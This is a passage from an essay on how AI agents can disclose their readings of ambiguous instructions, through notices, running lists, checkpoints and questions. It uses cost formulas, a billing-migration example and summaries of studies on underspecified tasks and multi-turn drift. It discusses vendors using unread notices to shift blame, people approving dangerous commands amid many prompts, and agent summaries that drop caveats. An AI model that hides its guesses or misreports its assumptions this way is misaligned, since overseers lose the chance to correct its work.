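One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Public accounts blamed the operators heavily, although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

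Notices could easily produce the same pattern. The company that supplies the agent decides when the notice appears, how long the pause lasts and how many other messages surround it. After a failure, the company can produce a record showing the exact sentence the developer ignored, which looks damning even if she had only thirty seconds to read the notice during a meeting. Notices also take little effort to produce, so a company worried about complaints has a reason to add them whether or not anyone reads them.

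The five conditions are a partial reply, because they make the principal answerable for little if she had no real chance to object. But somebody has to apply them, and hindsight makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. The phrase "reason to know" is particularly risky here. A court may fairly expect a merchant to open a confirmation that arrives on its own. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when they saw dozens of approval prompts, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that most people are unusually careless.

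It would therefore make sense for the vendor to have to show that the conditions held, since it chose the design and has the logs. It could record when the message appeared on screen, whether the user was active, and how often users object when the agent has misread them. If it can't show that people in the developer's position usually catch such mistakes, it shouldn't be able to rely on her silence.

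### Whether disclosure makes the agent's side careless

Notices might also lead to more mistakes. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the advisers knew the estimators had been told.

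The estimators discounted the advice more heavily after the disclosure, but not enough, and their estimates were about a dollar higher and further from the truth. One explanation is that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Another is moral licensing, in which people who have done something honest feel freer to behave badly. In this case, an adviser might think that someone who has been warned can look after themselves.

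There are two reasons not to apply this directly to an AI agent that misreads "deploy". The advisers gained from misleading people, whereas the agent normally gains nothing from choosing the wrong environment. And the estimators couldn't check the advice against anything they knew, while the developer knows what she meant. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that disclosure can improve advisers' behaviour if they can avoid the conflict of interest.

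But the people who build agents can feel licensed too. A vendor's engineers may put less work into making the agent read the team's installation script if they expect the developer to correct any error. Training that rewards an agent for stating assumptions might have a similar effect, without anyone feeling licensed, if it gave the agent credit even when it could have looked up the answer.

The earlier formulas show how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of notices. Suppose a silent agent misreads 10% of instructions. If the developer catches 80% of wrong readings, notices remain better than silence until the error rate with notices passes about 46%. If she catches only 30%, that threshold falls to about 14%. So when principals rarely object, even a small drop in care by the vendor could leave them worse off than they would be without notices.

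### Sharing the loss

Both objections are strongest against the idea that a notice transfers all responsibility to the principal. If it did, a vendor could use notices that people miss nine times in ten and owe nothing when they do. The developer would still lose about 55 minutes on average, nearly as much as if the agent had said nothing, and the vendor would have no reason to build an agent that asks.

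If the vendor always paid in full instead, the developer would have less reason to spend half a minute reading a clear message, and the vendor would probably make its agent ask about everything.

More plausibly, the notice adds to the developer's responsibility without ending anyone else's. Under Hand's rule, both sides can be careless at once. Suppose developers in her position catch only 30% of wrong readings, and the vendor knows this. Asking a question then loses less time than giving notice, so the vendor should have made the agent ask. But this developer was careless too, because she saw the notice, had twenty minutes to reply, and ignored it.

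If catching 80% is normal, the vendor was right to give a notice rather than interrupt her, and she bears more of the blame for the uncorrected error. The vendor may still be at fault for the misreading itself, for example if the installation script plainly showed that "deploy" meant production and the agent never opened it.

Blame has no fixed total, unlike a financial loss that a court divides between two parties, so one party's share can rise without lowering the other's. A manager can think worse of the developer for replying "thanks" without thinking any better of the vendor. Her own company may also be to blame if it gave the agent access to the live service and then told its developers to accept every message that wasn't marked urgent.

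## Notices in long tasks

An agent that works alone for a day interprets far more technical terms than it can discuss with its principal. Suppose it adopts 40 readings, independent of one another and each 95% likely to be right. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the expected number of mistakes is 40 × 0.05, or two. If each notice takes 20 seconds to read, the principal needs over 13 minutes to read all 40, and about 38 of them will need no correction.

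The 87% figure assumes that the readings are independent, but the expected number of mistakes is two either way. If one misunderstanding could make all 40 readings wrong, there would be a 5% chance of 40 mistakes and a 95% chance of none, which still averages two. Real tasks probably fall in between, because several readings often rest on the same evidence. An agent that wrongly thinks it is working for the sales team may misread "customer", "lead" and "account", and the developer could then correct all three in one reply.

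### Choosing the first five

By the earlier formula, a notice saves qd(L − r) on average, which is the chance of a timely correction, qd, times what the correction saves. If d is about the same for every notice, the agent can rank notices by q(L − r), the most each could save on average.

Suppose the developer leaves her agent a day's work. The agent has to move the active customers to a new billing program, archive the stale accounts, purge the test accounts and deploy the new version. The table lists eight of the agent's 40 readings, with made-up losses in minutes.

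| Adopted reading | q | L | r | q(L − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Active customers" are those who logged in during the last 90 days | 0.10 | 1,500 | 30 | 147 |
| "Deploy" means install on staging | 0.10 | 600 | 10 | 59 |
| "Archive" means move to cheaper storage | 0.04 | 1,200 | 50 | 46 |
| "Net price" means before tax | 0.05 | 500 | 20 | 24 |
| "Latest prices" means the September file | 0.20 | 100 | 10 | 18 |
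| A "week" starts on Monday | 0.20 | 40 | 5 | 7 |
| A "short date" puts the day first | 0.40 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Purge the test accounts" means delete every account with "test" in its name | 0.05 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The agent should show the top five notices first, which the principal can read in 100 seconds. They account for 294 of the 319 minutes that all 40 notices could save, if each of the 32 readings outside the table could save at most half a minute. Ranking by q alone would put the date format at the top.

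The purge comes last because a notice saves nothing when the deletion can't be undone. But qL for the purge is 150 minutes, five times the 30 minutes a question takes, so the agent should ask about its reading before deleting anything. If an agent ranked its notices without first removing the irreversible actions, the most dangerous reading would be at the bottom of the list, where it is easy to miss.

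Showing all 40 notices could also lower d, since people respond less to messages that rarely matter. If the developer catches 80% of the wrong readings among five notices but only 30% among 40, the five save her about 235 minutes on average and the 40 save about 96, before subtracting her reading time.

The agent may misjudge q, but it can often judge L better, by checking how many later steps would use the reading.

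### How the loss grows

The table treats r as fixed, but in a long task r grows as later work builds on the reading. Suppose the billing task takes eight hours. At minute 10 the agent lists the active customers, and every later step uses that list. The agent took "active" to mean having logged in during the last 90 days, but the developer meant customers who pay.

If she objects at minute 15, the agent discards five minutes of work and finishes five minutes late. If she objects at hour 6, it discards 350 minutes of work and finishes almost 14 hours after it started. If only half of the later work used the list, it would discard 2.5 minutes of work in the first case and 175 in the second.

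An hour of the agent's time usually costs much less than an hour of the developer's, but when an objection comes late, the developer also has to work out which results are wrong. By hour 6, these may include thousands of moved records, a set of totals and a report. The loss can also increase suddenly if the agent does something that can't be undone, such as emailing invoices at hour 5, before the developer objects at hour 6.

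Research agents show a milder form of this spread: Wen and colleagues found that their searches drifted further when the question lacked details.

### What agents gain by asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much missing information matters in long tasks. They removed one or two pieces of information from complete instructions for office work, code repair and jobs that combine several online tools. This gave them 285 underspecified versions, which they sorted by running agents on each one without the missing information:

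- In 121 versions, every run failed. They call these outcome-critical.
- In 94, at least one run succeeded but the results differed between runs. They call these divergent.
- In 70, the agents worked out what was missing and reached the same successful result every time. They call these benign.

They chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often missing information matters in practice, but it does show that some gaps need no question, even in long tasks.

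In the set that used online tools, five models averaged about 50% success on tasks with one piece missing and 39% on tasks with two missing. If each missing piece lowered the success rate independently, the second figure would be about 25%. So mistakes may compound less than the arithmetic for independent readings suggests. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different tasks and a model got credit if any of three attempts succeeded.

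Asking a simulated user recovered much of the loss in that set. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 78%, compared with 100% when it had the complete instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points, but Sonnet asked about half as many questions as GPT-5.2. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of work, and no model gained more than about seven points in the office tasks.

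Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. In 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told that a supervisor was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Compared with runs in which it couldn't ask, its average progress through the tasks was 25.6 points higher with the supervisor and 16.7 points higher with the executive.

The supervisor's extra questions each helped less than the executive's. Over the 300 runs, the executive's 124 questions added the equivalent of about 50 complete tasks, or 0.4 of a task each, while the supervisor's extra 142 added about 27, or 0.19 each. Pu and colleagues don't estimate the value of the user's time, but if a question takes 30 minutes, the executive's questions are worth asking only when a complete task is worth more than about 75 minutes of that time, and the supervisor's extra ones only when it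 is worth more than about 160.

The instruction about the executive told the agent to "make a reasonable assumption" on minor details but didn't ask it to state the assumption. The experiment therefore can't show whether notices would have recovered some of the lost progress with less trouble for the executive. The study also covers missing information rather than terms with several valid meanings. In a side experiment that replaced details with vague wording instead of deleting them, phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the details could make the gap easier to recognise. The ambiguity in an exact-sounding word like "deploy" may be even harder to recognise than that in a vague phrase.

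### When in a task a correction still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took 84 of these underspecified versions and supplied the missing information partway through. The agent received a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the complete task normally took. Such messages are close to what a principal writes when she objects, so the results are some of the best evidence on how the value of an objection falls with time.

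The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Online tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
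| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With online tools, information about the goal was nearly as useful 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but it lost most of its value by 30%. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of only five cases out of 18, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point was the first or second action. In a task like this, the agent should settle the goal before doing almost anything else.

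The code-repair results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In those tasks, agents given the information at 90% still did clearly better than agents given none. This may be partly because some of the tasks took a single action, so even the "late" information arrived immediately, and partly because an agent can often revise code in place but has to start over after calling the wrong series of tools.

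Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If V(0) is the value of the information at the start, its value at time t is at most

V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the agent's commitment. They define commitment as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. That can't be quite right, because if the very first action depended on the goal, the share would be 1 and the goal would already be worthless. The bound makes more sense if C(t) is the share of the whole task. In the billing example, commitment is then about 1% at minute 15 and 73% at hour 6, so the objection keeps up to 99% of its value in the first case and 27% in the second. An agent that has time to redo its work can do better than this.

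Agents left to themselves tended to ask questions late. In 300 sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Huang and colleagues also recommend clarifying open requirements before any action that depends on them, but their runs lasted at most five minutes.

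### Agents that hold on to an early assumption

Even a quick objection may not completely remove a wrong reading, because the agent's earlier messages stay in the text it works from. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average compared with receiving the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their performance, so the splitting itself did little harm.

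Models often filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed a complete answer too early, and then relied on that answer when new information contradicted it. Results also became erratic, with an average difference of about 50 points on a 100-point scale between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction.

Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. A final message restating every piece raised the average to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. The simulated user added facts but never told the model it was wrong, so a direct objection might work better than these figures suggest.

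The problem is smaller in newer models but hasn't disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models and found a loss of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a related failure in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported an old price after the user had revised it several times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier.

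To test whether the models' own words caused the failures, Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since repeated runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The average improvement was nearly the same when the replacement text was as long as the original, so a shorter history doesn't explain it.

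Replacing a single reply improved the result in 151 of 237 conversations that had gone badly. How close the reply was to the end hardly mattered, so an agent can't find the harmful message just by going back to the most recent one.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in models' performance over multi-turn conversations to a gap between what users intend and what models understand, rather than simply to unreliable models. They report a method that significantly reduces the drop. If they are right, stating a reading clearly could help, because it gives the user a chance to close the gap. But a wrong notice also adds one more wrong sentence to the agent's history. After an objection, the agent should write down the corrected reading and mark the old one as withdrawn, so that the two don't carry equal weight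 in the history.

### Notices that disappear during the run

A developer who starts an eight-hour task probably won't watch it. If she returns after four hours, she sees all the notices at once, and the one from minute 10 is nearly four hours old. If the agent has four hours of work that doesn't use the customer list, it can prepare for this by doing that work first, so that a wrong definition of "active customers" wastes almost no work.

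By the time the principal returns, the notice may be far up the screen, under an earlier heading that she has no reason to open. The agent may have lost the notice too. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system keeps the newest and most relevant information and drops the rest. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. A notice from minute 10 is old by hour 6 and may look irrelevant because nobody objected to it, so a system like this might drop it.

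Many agents summarise their earlier work to make room for more. A summary could easily turn "I took active customers to mean recent logins" into "Listed the 4,000 active customers", which no longer shows that the agent had to interpret the term. If each summary had an 80% chance of keeping a given caveat, only about a third of caveats would survive five summaries. The 80% is invented, and the real rate would have to be measured. An agent can reduce the risk by recording how it read each term in a file outside the conversation and rereading the file after each summary.

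A caveat can be lost in a single step when an agent delegates work. Suppose the main agent tells a sub-agent, which handles part of the work, to "prepare invoices for these 4,000 active customers". The main agent has already applied its definition of "active", so the sub-agent has no reason to question it. The sub-agent's report will list any assumptions it made itself, but not this one.

The labels on messages could make this worse. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives authority to a user's instructions but not to a model's earlier messages. Developers can also use the "user" label for other data they want to give the model. If the main agent's instruction reaches the sub-agent under that label, the main agent's guess about a term could gain the authority of an instruction. It is unknown whether this often causes trouble, but the remedy is simple. The main agent can write "these 4,000 customers logged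 in during the last 90 days; the developer hasn't confirmed that definition", and the sub-agent can repeat that sentence in its report.

### Objections to work under way

When the developer objects at hour 6, the agent may be halfway through moving customer records. Stopping immediately could leave some customers in both billing programs and others in neither. The agent should start no new steps that depend on the wrong reading, bring the current step to a safe point, and send the correction to every sub-agent that received the wrong reading. It then has to find the finished work that used the wrong reading, which is much easier if it recorded which steps depended on which readings.

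She may also know only that the result is wrong. If she writes "This isn't what I asked for", any of the 40 readings could be responsible. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for this situation, called Loci. The assistant records each reading as a rule that excludes some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci checks, for each remaining possibility, which recorded rules would have to be wrong for it to be what the user wants. A reading becomes suspect if it excludes many plausible possibilities.

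In one of their examples, a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant wrongly records "before 6 p.m." Suppose it also recorded "direct" and "under £200", and the user rejects the flight it proposes. If exactly one interpretation is wrong and all the possible flights are equally likely, the assistant can simply count:

| Recorded interpretation | Flights that break only this rule | Chance that it is the wrong one |
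|---|---|---|
| Before 6 p.m. | 6 | 67% |
| Under £200 | 2 | 22% |
| Direct | 1 | 11% |

The assistant should therefore check the departure time first. The full method also allows for several mistakes at once. If the evidence against an interpretation is strong, the assistant removes that interpretation without asking the user. If the evidence is moderate, the assistant asks the user, and otherwise it carries on.

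Morosini and colleagues tested this in a guessing game, in which the assistant identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. After a wrong guess, starting again took about 42 more exchanges on average, while Loci took about eight. Loci also did considerably better than asking the model to find its own mistakes. The main tests used small language models and simulated users, and the method needs a limited set of possible intentions, which a day of software work doesn't have. But the results support keeping a record of readings, because without one an agent can only guess where it went wrong or start again.

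A good record would also make restarting less wasteful. The restarts in this experiment kept only the knowledge that one guess was wrong. Laban and Hayashi found that models do well when they receive everything in one message, so a fresh run with the original instruction, the corrected reading and the other confirmed readings might work better than either repair or a blank restart. Nobody in these studies tried that combination.

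### Five ways to present the readings

The agent can send each notice as it arises, keep a running list of assumptions, present batches at checkpoints, ask questions while reversible work continues, or list everything in a final summary. The table compares these options for the eight-hour task, assuming that the reading from minute 10 is wrong, that all later work depends on it, and that the developer objects as soon as she reads about it. In this comparison, she looks at the list or attends a checkpoint every two hours and takes two minutes to answer a question.

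| Design | Her reading time | Delay to the agent | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices as they arise | 13 minutes for all 40 | None | 5 minutes if she reads the notice at minute 15, up to 470 if she misses it |
| Running list | 100 seconds for the top five, 13 minutes for all | None | 110 minutes |
| Batches at checkpoints | The same as for the list | Until she replies at each checkpoint | 110 minutes |
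| Questions during other work | 10 minutes for five questions | None while independent work lasts | None |
| Final summary | The same as for the list | None | 470 minutes |

These times follow from the assumptions, and none of the studies compares all five designs with real users.

Immediate notices can save the most work without delaying the agent, but only if the principal reads them. The evidence that many messages dull people's attention comes from permission prompts and applies to notices only by analogy. Immediate notices probably suit the few readings at the top of the ranking, particularly at the start, when she has just typed the instruction and is still at her desk.

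A running list lets her choose when to look, and gives the agent and its sub-agents a record that survives summarising. It should mark what has changed since her last visit, because rereading all 40 entries every two hours would take her almost an hour over the day. The small experiments described earlier give only weak evidence that such lists help people catch mistakes. Loci gives better evidence that they help with repairing errors afterwards, though only in simulations.

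Checkpoints make it more likely that she reads the list, since the agent waits for her. How often they should come is a matter of arithmetic. Let c be the minutes of her time that a checkpoint takes, λ the number of wrong readings that arise per minute, and w the loss, in her minutes, for each minute that a wrong reading stays in force. If checkpoints are T minutes apart, a wrong reading stays in force for T/2 minutes on average before she corrects it. The average loss per minute is

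c/T + λwT/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2c/λw). With two wrong readings in 480 minutes, λ is 1/240. If c is 5 and w is 0.5, checkpoints should come about every 69 minutes. If the wasted work matters less to her and w is 0.1, they should come about every two and a half hours.

The formula assumes that readings arise at an even rate and that the principal catches every error at the next checkpoint. Agents probably adopt their most consequential readings early, and the results on missing goals suggest that corrections to these lose value fastest with delay. So it makes sense to hold the first checkpoint soon after the agent has looked through the files, before it builds anything, and to space the others further apart.

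Asking questions has the best evidence, since both Pu and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues measured how answers affect an agent's success. But their simulated users answered at once or volunteered the information, which a developer in a meeting can't do. Asking in parallel also works least well for the most important readings, because if every later step depends on the meaning of "active customers", the agent has nothing else to do while it waits.

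The agent can still start reversible work on its best guess. If the principal takes 110 minutes to reply and the guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, going ahead wastes an average of 11 minutes of the agent's work, whereas waiting always takes the full 110. The message is then a notice about the work the agent can undo, but still a question about the invoices, which it can't recall. This works only if the agent stops before sending the invoices.

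A final summary comes too late to save the day's work, but it can still prevent later harm and inform colleagues. The agent should write it from the saved list of readings, not from memory, because by the end of the day its record of the conversation may no longer show that its reading of "active customers" was a guess.
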